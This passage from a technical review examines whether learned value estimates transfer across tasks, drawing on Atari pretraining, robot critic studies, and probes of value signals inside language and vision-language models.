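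A second version of the network was also trained to predict the experts' internal features from its own. A DQN computes its action values from its last features with a single linear layer, so this training encouraged the network to keep information about value. But each expert had a separate prediction network, so that information didn't need to be in a common format.

The table shows the average reward in each new game after 5 million frames.

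| New game | Random starting weights | Pretrained on experts' actions | Pretrained on experts' actions and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 203 | 309 | 173 |
| Gopher | 1,820 | 1,029 | 1,028 |
| Krull | 6,754 | 7,277 | 7,665 |
| Road Runner | 26,639 | 23,391 | 18,099 |
| Robotank | 21.1 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Star Gunner | 1,508 | 4,000 | 36,070 |
| Video Pinball | 10,383 | 57,114 | 15,409 |

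Pretraining clearly sped up learning in Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball. In Breakout, the agent pretrained on actions averaged a score of 102 after 2 million frames, compared with 5 for an agent that started from random weights. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to detect a ball from Pong, one of the 13 games used for pretraining. Pretraining slowed learning in Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the set.

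Training on the experts' features helped a lot in Star Gunner but did worse than copying actions alone in Breakout and Video Pinball, so extra information about value did not consistently help. Neither version transferred a value output to the new game, and features for things like balls and paddles best explain the gains.

### Pretraining on similar games

Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether transfer is easier between games that look and play alike. They sorted Atari games into five groups, including one of shooters (Space Invaders, Assault, Demon Attack and Phoenix). One network trained on 750,000 frames from a single game, and another trained on 750,000 frames from each game in the group. Both then had 100,000 steps to learn to play the single game.

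Of the 11 games tested, only Kangaroo clearly benefited from the extra games, its score rising from 489 to 994. Kung Fu Master's score hardly changed, and most others fell, including Crazy Climber's, which dropped from 52,036 to 21,830. The study normally used a fixed number of pretraining updates regardless of the amount of data. If it did so here, only about a quarter of the updates for the network trained on a group of games used the game being tested, which could explain part of the drop.

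During pretraining, the network learned to predict its future features, to work out which action had led from one frame to the next, and to reach arbitrary states. This training didn't use the games' own rewards, so the result is about general features and not about value in these games.

Another experiment in the study is more relevant to critics, because it shows how easily a network can lose what it has learned. Schwarzer and colleagues pretrained networks on the same game they would later play, and compared several ways of continuing the training:

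| Treatment of the pretrained layers | Median score (human = 1) |
|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.34 |
| Trained at the normal rate | 0.43 |
| Image layers frozen | 0.50 |
| Trained at a much lower rate | 0.68 |

They suspect that the first updates on the new objective disrupt useful features. A pretrained critic could lose a real advantage in the same way.

### Keeping or discarding the layers that compute value

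Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, mainly compared how well agents adapt to new tasks after meta-learning, which trains them specifically to adapt quickly, and after ordinary training on many tasks. Ordinary training did at least as well, but in Atari neither method did much better than training from scratch.

Their Atari agent was a version of Rainbow, a refinement of DQN. It trained on up to ten games with one shared set of outputs, then had 100,000 steps to learn each of five new games: Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Over ten runs per game, agents trained from scratch were competitive with the pretrained ones.

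Mandi and colleagues found that it made little difference whether they kept the whole pretrained network or kept only its image layers and gave the rest new random weights. They suspect that Atari games may share little knowledge that a network could transfer.

This comes close to testing value itself, because the discarded layers turned image features into action values. If those layers had learned a general way to compute value, keeping them should have helped. But pretraining lasted only a million steps, or about 100,000 per game if the ten games had equal shares, so the layers may not have learned much worth keeping. The image layers also gave no clear advantage over random weights, and without useful features in the new game, even a perfectly general way to compute value from them would have failed.

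Pretraining did help in the study's other two settings. In CoinRun, the agent moved to new levels of the same game. In RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the agent trained on ten tasks and moved to one it hadn't seen. The RLBench agent estimates action values for positions in space and moves the arm to the best one. With no training on the new task, it pushed a button in 63% of attempts and picked up a cup in 36%, but it never took the lid off a saucepan.

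In these cases, action values learned on some tasks were useful on another. Mandi and colleagues think the network had begun to recognize objects in general, which is often all it needs to find the right place to reach. A network that prefers to reach for objects would rank possible movements well in many tasks without measuring how close the agent is to success.

### Which parts of a world model transfer

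Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got better results in Atari with an agent that learns a model of the game and plans by searching through imagined moves. Their method, XTRA, builds on an earlier agent called EfficientZero, whose network has three parts:

- An encoder turns the picture into features.
- A dynamics network predicts how an action will change those features and what reward it will bring.
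- A prediction head estimates value and gives action probabilities, both of which guide the search.

XTRA trains all three parts on recorded play from several games. It keeps training on those games while learning a new one, but gives less weight to any game whose updates conflict with the new game's.

Xu and colleagues tested their pretraining method, XTRA, on five shooters and five maze games, each time pretraining on four games of one type and allowing 100,000 steps on the fifth. Compared with EfficientZero trained from scratch, XTRA's average score was 36% higher in the shooters and 11% higher in the maze games, although it scored lower in Amidar and Wizard of Wor. Pretraining on maze games had no clear benefit in shooters. After pretraining on eight more varied games, XTRA beat EfficientZero in four of five new games but did worse in Seaquest.

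To find what caused the gains, the researchers reused only some of the pretrained parts for the new shooter and gave the others random weights. The encoder alone helped slightly, and the encoder and dynamics network together accounted for most of the improvement. The pretrained prediction head had no significant effect on how fast the agent learned.

The old head did evidently help somewhat before the agent had trained on the new game. At that point, XTRA's average score in the shooters was 29% of what EfficientZero reached after 100,000 steps. In Phoenix, XTRA scored 8,073, against 10,955 for the trained EfficientZero agent. Xu and colleagues note that the head contains only a small share of the network's weights, which may be why the agent could still replace it quickly.

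The experiment doesn't isolate value, because the head also produces the action probabilities. In addition, the dynamics network predicts rewards, so an agent that keeps this network retains part of what it needs to estimate value, even with a new head.

### Training only the critic

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) isolates the critic. The study started with π0.5, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. In the main tests, the robot had to pick up everyday objects in simulated homes. Without further training, π0.5 succeeded about 30% of the time.

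In one method, called best-of-N, a frozen policy proposes 32 short sequences of movements, and a critic chooses the one with the highest estimated action value. The critic is a separate, smaller network that takes as input the policy's internal summary of the images and instruction, the robot's physical state, and the proposed movements. Only the critic learns, so any improvement over π0.5 must come from its choices.

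The reward is −1 for every step until the robot succeeds, and the discount factor is 0.995. The value is about −44 if success is 50 steps away and about −79 if it is 100 steps away. If the robot never succeeds, the value approaches −200. A given value corresponds to the same number of steps to success in every task, so a common format should be easier to learn here than in Atari. The critic also uses the same output for all tasks.

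Critics trained on enough different objects improved the robot's success with objects they had never seen. Success rose from 29% to 42% with atomizers and from 24% to 44% with wine bottles. These gains came mostly after the training set had grown to 144 tasks and included other bottle-like objects. A critic trained only on a spatula helped more with a knife than a critic trained only on a box did.

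Variety in the training objects mattered a great deal. With one scene per object, critics trained on one or four objects made the robot worse at picking up new objects than π0.5 alone, but critics trained on eight made it better. Training on 16 scenes with the same object wasn't enough. A critic trained on few objects apparently learns preferences that are wrong for others.

For wine bottles, training the critic worked better than training the policy. Two methods that updated the policy left the robot well below its original success rate, while best-of-N reached 44%. Best-of-N has an advantage here, though, because it only selects among movements that π0.5 already generates and can't damage the policy's ability to produce them.

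The benefit disappeared when the tasks had less in common. On LIBERO, another set of simulated robot tasks, new tasks often differed from the training tasks in layout, movements and goals. Critics trained on up to 64 of these tasks did not improve success on 25 others. Any shared format in these critics therefore seems limited to related tasks, or their features don't generalize well enough to new tasks for a shared format to help.

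### A head start that disappears

Korniak and colleagues also tested whether a pretrained critic learns new tasks faster. They took a critic trained on 64 tasks (eight objects, each in eight scenes) and continued training it on new ones. In one test only the scenes were new, and in the other the objects were new too. For comparison, they trained a second critic from random weights on the same tasks. Both critics guided the frozen π0.5 policy.

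Averaged over three runs, the pretrained critic began with a substantially higher success rate in both tests. The fresh critic caught up within one iteration and led from then on.

In each iteration of the study's standard multi-task setup, the robot makes 20 attempts at each task, and the critic is then updated 50,000 times. The comparison could therefore miss an advantage that lasts only for the first few thousand updates.

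The initial lead shows that something the critic had learned was useful on new tasks. It doesn't have to be an estimate of how well the attempt is going, because best-of-N only uses the critic to rank the movements available at one moment. A critic could start ahead by giving higher scores to movements that bring the gripper closer to the named object, even if its scores didn't reflect whether success was 20 steps away or 200.

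### Partly shared value or lost plasticity

The critic may have lost its lead because the tasks share only part of their value estimates. It might have learned a general rule, such as assigning higher value to moving towards the object, along with details that apply only to its original eight objects. The general rule would give it a head start on new tasks, but the details would cause errors until it unlearned them, which a critic trained from scratch would not have to do.

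The other explanation, which Korniak and colleagues suggest as a possibility, is loss of plasticity. In that case, the critic's estimates could be a good basis for the new tasks, but long training has left the critic less able to improve on those estimates. The researchers do not determine the cause. Both problems could occur together, and the early disruption that Schwarzer and colleagues describe could have contributed.

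Several experiments could help to separate these explanations. One would freeze the pretrained critic and train a fresh network to correct it:

Q(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) + Q_new(s, a)

The fresh network hasn't lost any plasticity, so if lost plasticity was the main problem, the combination should start ahead of a critic trained from scratch and at least keep pace with it. If the combination also falls behind, the old estimates are probably misleading on the new tasks.

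A second experiment would retrain the pretrained critic on its original 64 tasks after the policy had changed, again alongside a fresh critic. The pretrained critic would have to learn new values for familiar objects and scenes. The details it had already learned about objects should still help, so if it did worse than the fresh critic even on these tasks, that would suggest it had lost plasticity. Repeating the original test with a much lower learning rate would show whether the first updates had destroyed something useful.

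None of these experiments would show whether the critic's initial lead came from a general estimate of success or only from a good ranking of movements. To find out, before training the pretrained critic on the new tasks, researchers could compare its estimates at different moments with the returns that followed. They would have to calculate the correlation separately for each task and check that the critic predicts return better than elapsed time does. The robot's first attempts at the new tasks would already provide the data.

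## Value probes in agents built on language and vision-language models

In many recent general-purpose agents, a language model or a vision-language model chooses the actions. Some of these agents have a critic, a component that learns to estimate value. Others learn without one, so researchers have to examine their internals to find out whether they represent value at all. Several groups did this in 2026, and a few tested whether one readout works on more than one task.

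### Agents with and without a critic

Developers who train a language model with PPO usually train a critic alongside it. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that this critic is about as large as the model, which roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

GRPO, a widely used alternative, has no critic. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline. If three of eight attempts at a math problem succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the baseline is 0.375. Each success then has an advantage of 0.625 and each failure has an advantage of −0.375, before any rescaling. The average estimates value, but the algorithm computes it from the rewards, outside the network, so training doesn't require any layer to represent it.

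Some vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, have a value head, and others do not. In models trained with PPO, the value head often takes features from the vision-language backbone as input. If the head's estimates are accurate, those features must contain information about value. That information may come from training the head, if this training also updates the backbone. If it doesn't update the backbone, the head is much like a probe. Models trained with GRPO have no value head, and neither do models that only imitate demonstrations, such as Gato.

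A robot model can become competent through training with either GRPO or PPO. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the model OpenVLA-OFT in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. The model succeeded 28.1% of the time after imitation alone, 94.1% after GRPO and 97.7% after PPO. PPO's lead was larger on altered versions of the tasks, where the model succeeded 77.1% of the time after PPO and 60.6% after GRPO.

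### One value scale for many robot tasks

Fei and colleagues propose the World Critic Model, a critic that receives the last few camera frames and the instruction. It learns to predict both the value and the next frame's features. Failed episodes end with a large penalty and successful ones with none, and the method rescales returns to between −1 and 1. One value head can therefore serve different instructions on one scale.

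As with BRC's task embeddings, two tasks could still use different features in earlier layers. Fei and colleagues tested the method on 149 simulated tasks from four benchmarks, but they measured only how often the robots succeeded and did not examine how the critic represents value. Replacing the usual critic raised success on altered ManiSkill tasks from 49.3% to 64.4% with π0.5, and from 77.1% to 77.9% with OpenVLA-OFT.

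### A linear readout in place of a critic

Choi and colleagues' POISE method directly tests whether value can be read from the actor in models trained without a critic. It uses linear regression to predict how likely a model is to solve a problem. The inputs are the model's activations at the end of the problem and during its reasoning, plus a measure of how uncertain it was about each next token. Training uses this prediction in place of a critic's estimate.

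A baseline computed from an attempt's own activations would cause trouble. If the readout could tell perfectly whether an attempt was correct, the baseline would equal the reward, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. POISE therefore samples two attempts at each problem and computes the baseline for each from the activations of the other:

A₁ = R₁ − b(attempt 2)

A₂ = R₂ − b(attempt 1)

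Without this swap, the score on seven math benchmarks was 40.7%, compared with 50.1% for the full method and 49.3% for PPO with a separate critic.

On math problems with Qwen3-4B, a readout of the activations during reasoning correlated at 0.821 with the actual success rate over eight attempts. Activations at the end of the problem gave 0.569, and response length alone gave 0.494. Next-token uncertainty reached 0.780 without any activations, so much of the signal is also present in the model's outputs. Combining all the inputs gave the highest correlation.

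Before using the readout in training, Choi and colleagues tested it on four models and five datasets covering math, coding, tool use and instruction following. They fitted a new readout for each combination of model and dataset, so these tests don't show whether the subjects share a value direction. They then trained Qwen3-4B and another model by reinforcement learning on six subjects. They kept updating the readout, and its accuracy stayed about the same throughout Qwen3-4B's training.

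The readout also predicts a narrower quantity than the value a game critic estimates. Its target is the chance of solving a given problem, which is the same for both attempts at that problem. It can therefore predict well from the problem's difficulty alone, without detecting whether the current attempt is going well, much as a game probe can predict well from the level alone. Choi and colleagues leave estimates for individual tokens and for the turns of a longer task to future work.

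### A small set of "value neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for units whose activations predict whether a language model will answer correctly. They trained a small two-layer network to make this prediction from one layer's activations, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. They found that predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the inputs left, and they call the remaining units value neurons.

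The main models had already been through reinforcement learning on math problems, but that training doesn't seem to have created the neurons. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B with the top 1% in two models that other researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.283 for one trained model and 0.290 for the other, compared with about 0.005 for random sets. An overlap of 0.283 means that about 44% of the neurons in each set are also in the other.

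The neurons also recur across datasets. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the sets of neurons for two math datasets and a science quiz overlapped more than random sets would, and the overlap grew sharply as the researchers kept fewer neurons.

Shared neurons don't imply a shared direction, because the same neuron could raise the estimate in one task and lower it in another. The probe is also nonlinear, so it may not have a single value direction.

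Applying a trained probe to another dataset is a better test, and Xu and colleagues did this once for value. A probe fitted on one set of math problems with Llama-3.1-8B predicted success on another set with a score of 0.692 (guessing gives 0.5). Question length alone scored 0.661. The probe made its prediction before the model had written anything, which is harder than judging a finished answer. Still, the result is weak evidence of a shared format, even between two math datasets.

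Removing the neurons had large effects. The researchers set the top 1% in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero and measured its accuracy on math problems:

| Layer | Unchanged model | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.2% | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 75.2% | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Removing neurons picked with a math probe in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on simpler math problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the science quiz, but changed by less than four points on two tests of factual recall.

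These neurons matter for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that this is because they represent value. Solving a math problem takes many steps, so any damage to the network has more chances to cause an error than it does in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary. They add that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on other attempts might select different neurons.

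Xu and colleagues also look for "dopamine neurons", which track changes in value during an attempt. This target is closer to a game critic's because it concerns progress within one attempt. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had studied a similar signal in Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. To measure the change at each paragraph, Xu and colleagues let the model finish its answer many times from before and after that paragraph. If it succeeds 40% of the time before and 90% after, the change is about 0.5. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.281 with the measured changes, even after the researchers excluded changes smaller than 0.3.

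### Directions that carry over from a game

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, came closer to the cross-game probe test by taking a direction from a guessing game and applying it unchanged to math and code. In the game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. The researchers had another model write 300 such games in the style of Qwen3-8B, then ran Qwen3-8B on the text without training it to play.

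The direction was the average activation after the word or mark that satisfies the rule, minus the average before it, in the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule. It separated "before" from "after" with a score above 0.95 on 25 new rules. Position may explain part of that score, because "after" always comes later in the paragraph.

This problem affects the tests on other tasks less. On competition math problems, activations lay further along the direction when Qwen3-8B judged its own answer to be correct, and dropped just before it changed its approach. They were also higher for working code than for the same code with its lines shuffled, though ordinary bugs made less difference. The model reconsidered its work less often when Jiang and colleagues pushed activations up along the direction, and more often when they pushed them down.

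This is unusually good evidence that one direction has similar effects in quite different tasks. But the math tests compared the direction with the model's own assessment of its answer, which can be confident and wrong. A study of game agents would compare the direction with the returns the agent later received. Jiang and colleagues also note that they focused on one model and that their direction may include features specific to the guessing game.

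*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes a related experiment in which language models learned by reinforcement in a maze whose symbols had no obvious good or bad associations. The researchers extracted one direction from rewarded moves and another from punished ones, and tested both on unrelated tasks. The punishment direction promoted words about failure and aligned with negative emotions. The paper concludes that training used the models' existing representation of how well things were going. If that is right, a language model may already have a partly shared format before it plays its first game, whereas an Atari agent that starts from random weights has to develop one. However, a direction that separates reward from punishment does not necessarily predict how much reward is still to come.

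### One progress probe for several robot tasks

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a single linear probe on several robot tasks. They used π0.5, fine-tuned on demonstrations without reinforcement learning. The probe, trained only on successful demonstrations, predicts the fraction of an episode that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

This label resembles value in a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until success, but it isn't the same. An episode with 50 of 100 steps left and one with 200 of 400 left both have the label 0.5, although the second has four times as many steps to go.

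To detect failures, the researchers compare the prediction with a clock:

score = predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here t is the number of steps taken and μ is the average length of a successful episode. If μ is 200 and the probe predicts 0.8 at step 100, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used one probe for all six simulated tasks. It distinguished failed episodes from successful ones with a score of 0.909, where guessing gives 0.5. They then fitted probes on three tasks and tested them on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing the six. These probes scored 0.900 on average, so they worked almost as well on unseen tasks. In the same test on a real robot arm, probes distinguished the moments after a failure from other moments with an average score of 0.81.

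The clock makes these scores hard to interpret. Suppose a probe always predicts 0.5, successful episodes last 200 steps and failed ones run to 400. The monitor's score then peaks at 0.5 in a successful episode and 1.5 in a failed one, so it separates them perfectly without any information from the network. None of the published baselines uses the clock alone. The real-robot results also come from only 20 attempts per task. On the coffee-bean pouring task, a probe fitted on all six tasks scored 0.26, well below chance, while probes fitted without that task averaged 0.84.

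On successful episodes, the probe of π0.5 predicted progress with an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for a probe of PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built. Training on robot actions therefore seems to make progress easier for a probe to read, though much of the information is already available in a model that never learned to control a robot. The tasks are also much more alike than Atari games, since they use the same robot arm and mostly involve picking things up and putting them somewhere.

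### Values that don't decide the action

An actor can choose well without representing value. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite case, in which an agent contains information about value but still chooses badly. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 to act, without training them.

In the first environment, the model moves through a 5×5 grid towards a goal and can see only the neighboring cells. The prompt lists every cell it has seen so far. A linear probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts the distance to the goal after each of the four moves. This distance is the length of the shortest path, counting unseen cells as free. It differs from value in the usual sense because it assumes that the agent will take that path. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on only 12.6% of maps, often because it kept moving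 back and forth.

The second environment, WebShop, is a simulated online store where the reward depends on how well the purchase matches a request. Luo and colleagues estimated the action value of clicking on a product under the model's own policy by letting the model continue 40 times after the click and averaging the final rewards. They then used a linear probe to predict which of two products had the higher value, based on the model's activations at the product names in the prompt before it chose.

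| Environment and model | Model chose correctly | Probe was correct | Model wrong, probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% |

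The comparison favors the probe because it learned from correct answers on 1,200 maps, while the models had no training on the grid. A probe can learn to combine facts that the model never combines. That probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the probe also found the right move when a known obstacle forced a detour. Distance to the goal alone would not identify that move.

The researchers then tried to change the models' choices. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. They got better results with a direction learned from natural changes in the activations, such as those that occur when the prompt marks a cell as blocked instead of free. Pushing along this direction towards the move the probe favored raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%. In WebShop, the larger model's average reward rose from 0.358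 to 0.452. Random directions of the same size did not consistently shift the models' preferences. But marking a cell as blocked changes more than value, so the method may work partly by signaling which moves are blocked.

Luo and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each environment and didn't test either probe on the other environment. Neither probe could be used there without changes, since one predicts four distances from the end of the prompt and the other compares the names of two products.

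The results suggest that a value signal can be readable without being a goal. If an agent often takes the action with the lower reading, and changing the reading barely affects its choices, the signal is closer to knowledge about the task than to something the agent pursues. That would be true even if the same direction could be used to read value in every environment. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that raising an option's reading in the prompt didn't make Qwen3-8B choose it more often.

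These models may still have goals despite the gap. In WebShop, a model may prefer products for reasons that the reward doesn't measure, and in the grid it may be pursuing the goal without using the relevant information it encodes. Reinforcement learning on these tasks might also strengthen the link between value and choice, since it rewards a model for acting on such information. Luo and colleagues did not train the models, so they did not test this.
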